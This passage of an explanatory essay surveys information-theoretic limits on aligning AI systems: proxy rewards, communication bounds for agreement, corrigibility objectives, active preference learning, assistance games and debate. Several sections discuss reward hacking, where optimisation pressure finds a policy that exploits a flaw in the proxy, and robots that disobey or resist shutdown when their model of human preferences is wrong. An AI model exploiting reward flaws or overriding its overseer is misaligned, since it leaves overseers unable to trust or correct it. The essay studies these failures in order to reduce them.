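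Suppose 90% of the starting policies are ordinary, with a true value of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0. Nearly all the rest are good, with a true value of 0.9 and a proxy reward of 1. One policy in a million has a true value of −1 but gets a proxy reward of 3 by exploiting a flaw in the proxy.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.54 |
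| 2 | 0.02% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 61% | −0.27 |
| 8 | 99% | −0.98 |

The proxy is the same in every row. It helps until the agent optimises hard enough to find the one policy the proxy scores wrongly.

As Marklund and colleagues point out, developers already limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving away from its pretrained version and by stopping training early. But Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that some proxy and some λ do better than no optimisation, perhaps slightly. It gives no method for finding the right λ, which depends on the starting policies. If the exploit made up one starting policy in 1,000, λ = 4 would give an average of −0.93, and even λ = 2 would do worse than ignoring the proxy. A pretrained model whose training data included a lot about cheating on tests might be a riskier starting point in this respect.

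Limiting an agent's capabilities also gives up much of what it could achieve, so Marklund and colleagues consider reducing the risk without this loss an important open problem.

### How much talking does agreement take?

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the overseer sends one message and the agent never replies. In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a score from 0 to 1 to every state of a task, and a task has up to D states. The agents exchange messages until, for every objective, the scores that any two of them expect are within ε of each other, with a probability of more than 1 − δ.

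An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), describes how two agents, Alice and Rob, take turns sending messages. Suppose a summary scores 1 if it is both short and correct, and 0 otherwise, and each property has an independent 50% chance. Alice has checked that the figures are correct but doesn't know the length. Rob knows the summary is short but hasn't checked the figures. Alice reports that she expects a score of 0.5. She would have reported 0 if the figures were wrong, so Rob now knows they are right. He reports 1, and they agree.

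The two agree so quickly partly because they started with the same probabilities, which theorists call a common prior. Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that the number of messages two such agents need depends on ε and δ but not at all on the number of states. Nayebi considers a common prior unrealistic for a person and an AI system, and drops the assumption. He proves that there are then objectives and starting beliefs for which every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

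M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

Doubling the number of objectives therefore doubles the number of bits, while doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Making the tolerance ten times smaller adds only a fixed number of bits for each objective and pair of agents. In a post about the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi points out that N² becomes N if the AI systems have to agree with people but not with each other. He thinks the number of objectives is the main bottleneck.

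The formula leaves out an unknown constant, so it shows how the number of bits grows but not the actual number. Ignoring that constant, two agents with a tolerance of 0.01 would need about 27,000 bits for a thousand objectives and 27 million bits, or a few megabytes, for a million. Nayebi describes encoding "all human values" as inherently intractable, but this follows only if the number of objectives is astronomical. His worst case has a separate objective for every state. A task with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states, which would be far too many objectives to encode. Like Marklund and colleagues' independent outcomes, this worst case leaves out the general principles that let people judge a new situation from old ones.

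The count also depends on how one divides preferences into objectives. Treating "what the overseer wants" as a single objective would make M equal to 1 without making her any easier to understand. The agents would then have to agree on only one expected score for the task, which is much less than agreeing on how good every state would be.

### Large numbers of states

Nayebi's lower bound is stronger if each bit of a message can change the odds between two states by at most a fixed factor and the agents first use a particular method to reach a common prior. The bound then gains a term proportional to both D, the number of states, and the distance between the agents' original beliefs. An upper bound for a more general method also contains a term proportional to D, so the dependence on D is real for this class of methods.

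Agents with limited computing power may have to learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents disagree only about an event with a probability of one in a million, they will need about a million samples before they are likely to see it. Nayebi constructs cases in which this probability shrinks exponentially with D, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially. From this and the previous result, he concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces.

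This is a good argument against relying on random testing, but it doesn't apply to testers who know which states to check. Nayebi recommends concentrating tests on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety. Agents can also meet his main criterion while ignoring rare disasters. An event with a probability of one in a million changes an expected score by at most 0.000001, so two agents could agree to within 0.01 without discussing it. The framework can handle rare events only if someone defines an objective that focuses on them.

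Nayebi also calculates that two agents with limited computing power could need a number of steps that is about 19 trillion digits long, even with a common prior, a single objective and the very loose tolerances ε = δ = 0.5. This is an upper bound for one particular method, so agreement may take far fewer steps.

### Can pretraining pay the cost in advance?

In the theorem, communication means the messages the agents exchange. Nayebi compares these messages to the ratings, pairwise preferences and safety flags that developers collect today. What an agent knows before the first message is part of its starting beliefs and does not count as communication.

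A commenter on Nayebi's post raised a version of the pointing argument, saying that needing many bits is less of a problem if a model can deduce nearly all of human values in pretraining and developers only have to supply a pointer. Nayebi replied that the lower bound still applies, because the model must already have resolved the same ambiguity to use the pointer, so the same information is needed either way. The commenter agreed, but added that 30 trillion tokens contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

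That figure works out to about 33 bits per token. At 1 bit per token, the text would contain 30 trillion bits. Thinking Machines cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter, at which a network with a trillion parameters could store about 2 trillion bits, so the commenter's point still holds after the correction.

Nayebi is right that the information has to come from somewhere, which also follows from the data processing inequality. But his theorem sets a minimum number of bits for the messages under the worst possible starting beliefs, and pretraining changes those beliefs. If text gives a model roughly the same beliefs as its overseer, the two may need far fewer messages than in the worst case, and the theorem allows this. Economics also supports the commenter's position, because developers can download text in bulk while each comparison takes up an overseer's time.

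### Fewer objectives

Nayebi's remedy is to agree on less. He suggests a short list of objectives for each use, since a coding agent doesn't need to settle questions of ethics, or a small set that almost everyone could accept. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes such a set for corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it and switch it off. In order of priority, its five objectives are:

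1. deferring to people, which includes waiting for approval
2. keeping the off switch available
3. telling the truth
4. having little impact on the rest of the world
5. doing the task

The order is strict, so the system may never give up any of a higher objective to gain on a lower one. Nayebi proves that a system pursuing these objectives optimally is corrigible in a mathematical game about an off switch, even when the players see only part of the situation.

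One commenter objected that a system with strict priorities will in practice pursue only the first, because it can nearly always do something to make success there slightly more certain. Nayebi answered that the four safety objectives concern only the current step. For example, the system satisfies the first completely by waiting, so it can then consider the others. The commenter accepted this for the formal model, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI system whose objectives concern only the current step.

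Another reader asked whether the list needed a sixth objective, that the system should not kill everyone. Nayebi said that this fits under low impact. It may well, and having only five objectives keeps M small, but deciding which impacts count as low could take a great deal of information about what people value. Shortening the list helps much less if developers fold preferences into the remaining objectives than if they leave them out.

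### What each theorem supports

Both theorems turn a shortage of bits into a failure, as Fano's inequality does, but they count the bits in different places.

| | Marklund and colleagues | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|
| Bits counted | Information about the true reward in the finished proxy | Messages that the agents exchange |
| Goal | Average true reward above a threshold | Similar expectations about every objective |
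| What raises the cost | Rare safe outcomes, and uncertainty about which will be attainable | More objectives, more agents and, for some methods, more states |
| Pretraining text | Counts towards the total if it informs the proxy about U | Shapes the starting beliefs, before counting begins |
| Strength | Holds for every case that meets the conditions | Holds for the worst case |

The result of Marklund and colleagues is more relevant to deciding how hard to optimise. It supports advising against letting a very capable agent maximise a fixed reward for outcomes when that reward rests on little information, even if the reward worked well with weaker agents. It doesn't establish that a safe reward needs terabytes, because that figure depends on nearly all outcomes being unsafe for unrelated reasons. The theorem also doesn't directly cover today's language models after training, when they are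 no longer explicitly maximising a reward, though Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such models might behave as if they were.

Nayebi's result is more useful for deciding what to ask people about. If developers need every group of overseers to agree separately on every principle, they should expect the amount of communication required to rise quickly. They can reduce it by dropping principles that a system doesn't need for its job. But agreement is a weaker goal than safety. If Alice and Rob both expect a plan to score 0.9 and it turns out to be a disaster, they have still met Nayebi's criterion.

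## Can questions or more computation get round the limits?

The overseer in Marklund and colleagues' model must finish her message before anyone knows which situations will arise. A system that can ask questions later needs answers only about situations that do arise, so their bound doesn't apply to it unchanged. The data processing inequality still applies if we count the overseer's answers as data. A yes-or-no answer adds at most 1 bit, and the system can get closer to that limit by choosing its questions well.

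If there are 1,024 equally likely intents and the overseer never makes a mistake, a system that asks about one intent at a time needs about 512 questions on average. It needs 10 if each question splits the remaining candidates in half.

Well-chosen comparisons can't overcome non-identifiability, but asking the overseer a question in words sometimes can, as with the Finnish quotations. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), language models interview users with open-ended questions and invent borderline cases for them to judge.

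### Choosing the next question

Active preference learning is the study of how a system should pick its questions. A common rule is to ask the question with the greatest expected information:

expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | intent).

The first term measures how unsure the learner is about the answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the intent, because the overseer might make a mistake or have no strong preference. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) explains that the best question has a high first term and a low second one, which means the candidate intents lead to confident but conflicting predictions.

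For example, suppose that when an overseer prefers one of two summaries, she picks it 90% of the time, and when she likes them equally, she picks at random.

| Question | H(answer) | Average H(answer given intent) | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the candidate intents favour the first summary | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| A quarter of them favour it | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 bits |
| All of them favour it | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
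| Under all of them, she likes both equally | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A system that simply asked whatever it was least sure about would rate the last question as highly as the first.

Questions that the overseer can answer confidently are also easier for her. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), each participant answered 30 questions about how a robot should move, 15 selected by expected information and 15 by an older method, volume removal. Participants found the expected-information questions easier, and in two tasks they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. Volume removal can fail badly because it may ask someone to compare a path with itself, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out.

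Choosing comparisons carefully can also greatly reduce the number of labels needed for language models. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, picked comparisons where their preference model was uncertain, while keeping the prompts varied. Their method needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two popular datasets of human preferences.

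*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a bigger gain at Google DeepMind. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with 200,000. It prioritises informative questions, but it also updates both the reward model and the language model as answers arrive, and slightly raises every reward signal. The choice of questions may therefore account for only part of the gain. The researchers expect a million labels to achieve what would ordinarily take a billion, but this is an extrapolation.

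Active selection doesn't always help much. If random questions already split the candidates evenly, 17 of them will identify one intent out of 1,024 with 99% probability, so choosing perfectly would save only seven questions. Active selection saves many more when useful questions are rare. In the earlier footnote example, one well-chosen comparison could replace 459 random ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) notes that simple baselines can be competitive when a model starts with strong knowledge from pretraining.

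Finding the best sequence of questions can also take too much computation. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes the general problem as NP-hard, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in reasonable time. Practical methods usually choose one question at a time.

### Assistance games

A system can also learn from what the overseer does while they work together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the reward U, but only the human knows U. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to keep learning what she wants, and she has a reason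 to teach it.

In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. She values a paperclip at some number between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 minus that number. The robot considers every number in that range equally likely. She goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two staples. The robot concludes that a paperclip is worth somewhere between 0 and 0.5 to her, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

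In the best strategy for both players, she makes one of each whenever she values a paperclip between about 0.446 and 0.554. Her choice then carries 1.39 bits on average, compared with 1 bit if she always makes what she likes best. The data processing inequality still holds, but she is putting more information into the data.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Early assistance games were tiny because a robot has to plan for every reward it considers possible. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger one in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. Only the human player sees the plan of a house. Both the human and the assistant gain a point when either places or removes a block correctly, and lose a point for a mistake. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. If all were equally likely, it would take about 1,300 bits to identify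 one, but houses have a lot of structure, so an assistant that has seen other houses needs fewer.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm built at most 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think it struggled because it had to learn to guess the plan and to act on its guesses from the same noisy score. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates the two:

1. A neural network looks at everything both players have done and predicts which block belongs in each position.
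2. It also predicts what the human will do next.
3. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of actions.
4. The assistant takes the action that the search favours, and training improves the predictions by comparing them with the real plan and the human's real actions.

The researchers trained the assistant with a simulated human and tested it on new houses. They compared it with an assistant that predicts what the human would do next, like an autocomplete program, and with a version of that predictor fine-tuned to imitate an expert helper.

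| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too tall. When the player removed a single block, the assistant removed the other extra blocks, so it inferred much more from the correction than the position of one block.

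These results show that an assistant can act usefully while still unsure of the goal. Some of the work, such as digging foundations, takes very little knowledge of the plan. The researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to single moves in a building game.

### When the model of the overseer is wrong

An assistance game relies on a model of how the human's actions depend on what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's conclusions from one action depend on her whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. If the robot's model of that policy is wrong, more observations can make the robot more confident in a false conclusion.

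Suppose an assistant assumes that an overseer cares only about length and chooses the length she prefers 90% of the time. She actually wants Finnish quotations translated, and the translated summaries happen to be longer. Each time she asks for a translated summary, the assistant's odds that she likes long summaries rise by a factor of nine. If the odds start even, they are 59,049 to 1 after five requests. If she then asks for a short summary of an English report, the assistant will treat her request as a mistake and write a long one. It will take five requests for short summaries to bring the odds back to even.

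Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found this kind of failure in simulations. They proved that, with a correct model, a robot that infers what a person wants does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and does better if the person makes mistakes. But when they removed features that mattered to the person from the robot's model, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient one. They therefore recommended giving the model too many features rather than too few.

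They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to do what the person asked. If the robot has the right features, the inferred preferences will nearly always match the order in this way. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. The test worked in their simulations, but it would not catch the mistake about Finnish, because a liking for long summaries explains all of those orders.

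Other researchers have tried to improve the model of the human. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the assumption that the human is rational and made larger games solvable. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, then built a model that combined imitating their moves with planning. It finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, close to real players' 80%, while a model trained only to maximise reward finished 99%.

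The researchers gave the Minecraft players a plan to follow, so they knew what each player wanted and could tell which moves were mistakes. This avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but nobody has such a plan for most of what people want. Carey (2017) concludes in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that developers also need a shutdown command that works even when the system's model of human preferences is wrong, since such a system may never converge on the correct model.

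### Information that is present but out of reach

Assistance games are also limited by computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant who play the same game many times. With these methods, the players' long-run average score is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of strategies would achieve. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. Further rounds would supply more information, but the problem would remain intractable.

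Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could infer, so it doesn't account for the computation that inference requires. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses an encrypted message to illustrate how this differs from what an observer with limited computing power can infer.

In a toy version of RSA, a common encryption method, an overseer numbers eight equally likely intents from 1 to 8, cubes the number of her intent, divides by 33 and sends the remainder. Intent 5 becomes 26, because 125 is 3 × 33 + 26. Anyone who knows this rule can encrypt all eight numbers and see which one gives 26, so her message carries all 3 bits of information about her intent. Real RSA uses numbers hundreds of digits long. The encrypted message still determines the original, but there are too many possibilities to try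 them all, and no publicly known method recovers the original in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a set of predictors that the observer is able to use. If a predictor gives the true intent probability p, its surprise is log₂(1/p). Then

usable information = lowest average surprise without the message − lowest average surprise with it.

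The encrypted message in the toy example leaves the average surprise at 3 bits for predictors that can't decrypt anything, so it provides 3 − 3 = 0 bits of usable information. The decrypted message provides 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If the set contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

### Does decryption break the inequality?

Xu and colleagues show that computation can create usable information, so usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality. They write that their framework violates the inequality, but the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which is 3 bits both before and after decryption.

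The blogger lydianottingham offers another defence of the inequality, arguing that information enters through the choice of processing. In one example she takes from other researchers, someone makes data more useful by subtracting their true mean. Her argument holds there, because whoever chose that step must already have known the mean. She also argues that a codebreaker needs to know the language to recognise the real message. However, the public key is known in the RSA example, so the codebreaker can encrypt each candidate and look for a match, as with the number 26. Decryption then takes a lot of computation but no further information about the message.

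Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, agree that computation creates something useful, and say that what it creates is not information in Shannon's sense. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules already determine the best moves, but AlphaZero needed a great deal of computation to find good ones.

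They also trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. The starting row always determines the final one. The models soon learned to predict the final row under one rule, made no progress under another, and kept improving under a third as they used more computation. The three rules are about equally short, so a short description doesn't guarantee that a model can work out what follows from it.

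A system can likewise work out consequences of an overseer's values that she never drew. Suppose she tells it to publish each department's total pay and never to reveal anyone's salary. These instructions conflict for a department with one employee, and the system can find the conflict by computation alone, even though she has never noticed it. But if nothing in its data helps show which instruction should give way, more computation won't help, and it should ask her. She may also reject something that follows from her own instructions, in which case they didn't describe her intent exactly.

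### Debate

Computation by AI systems can also help an overseer judge things she couldn't check alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose that two systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which answer is right. Each system tries to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors.

For example, suppose a summary gives the total of 1,024 figures and the overseer has time to check only one of them. One system defends the total and the other says it is wrong. The defender must give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the two must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the critic picks it. The defender then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds a single figure is left, and the overseer can reliably judge the total by looking up that figure.

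Irving and colleagues prove that if debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a moderate amount of computation can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. With only one debater, she can verify answers to problems in the class NP, which have a short proof that is quick to check. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, and it includes questions about who wins many kinds of games. The theorem doesn't establish whether real systems will find the best arguments, or whether real people will judge each step correctly.

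Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story but could see quotations from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. When the judge was another language model, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. The judges got facts from the quotations as well as arguments from the models, so the improvement isn't due to computation alone.

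All those questions had a correct answer in the text. When the question is about what the overseer wants, a debater can show her consequences she had overlooked, or point out a hidden error message like the one in Lang and colleagues' example. But the verdict still depends on her final judgement, so if she always mistakes confident prose for correct prose at that point, both debaters will learn to sound confident.

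### Tools and tests

A system that runs a program, measures something or looks up a price receives new data from the world, so it can learn facts that its overseer doesn't know and that its training data lacked. Those facts often settle what it should do. For example, a price check shows which bag of rice to buy if the overseer wants to save money, but the system can't learn from prices whether she does.

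Software tests have the same limit. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training a coding assistant in an assistance game where the goal is a set of tests, some of which the human can't see. This would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs that the human would miss. Running the tests shows whether a program passes them, but the information about what the program should do comes from the person who wrote them, so the tests are a kind of label.

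A tool can supply information about what people want when it gives access to something they have said or done. For example, a search program that finds the overseer's old complaint about untranslated Finnish quotations supplies the bit that a thousand English comparisons could not.
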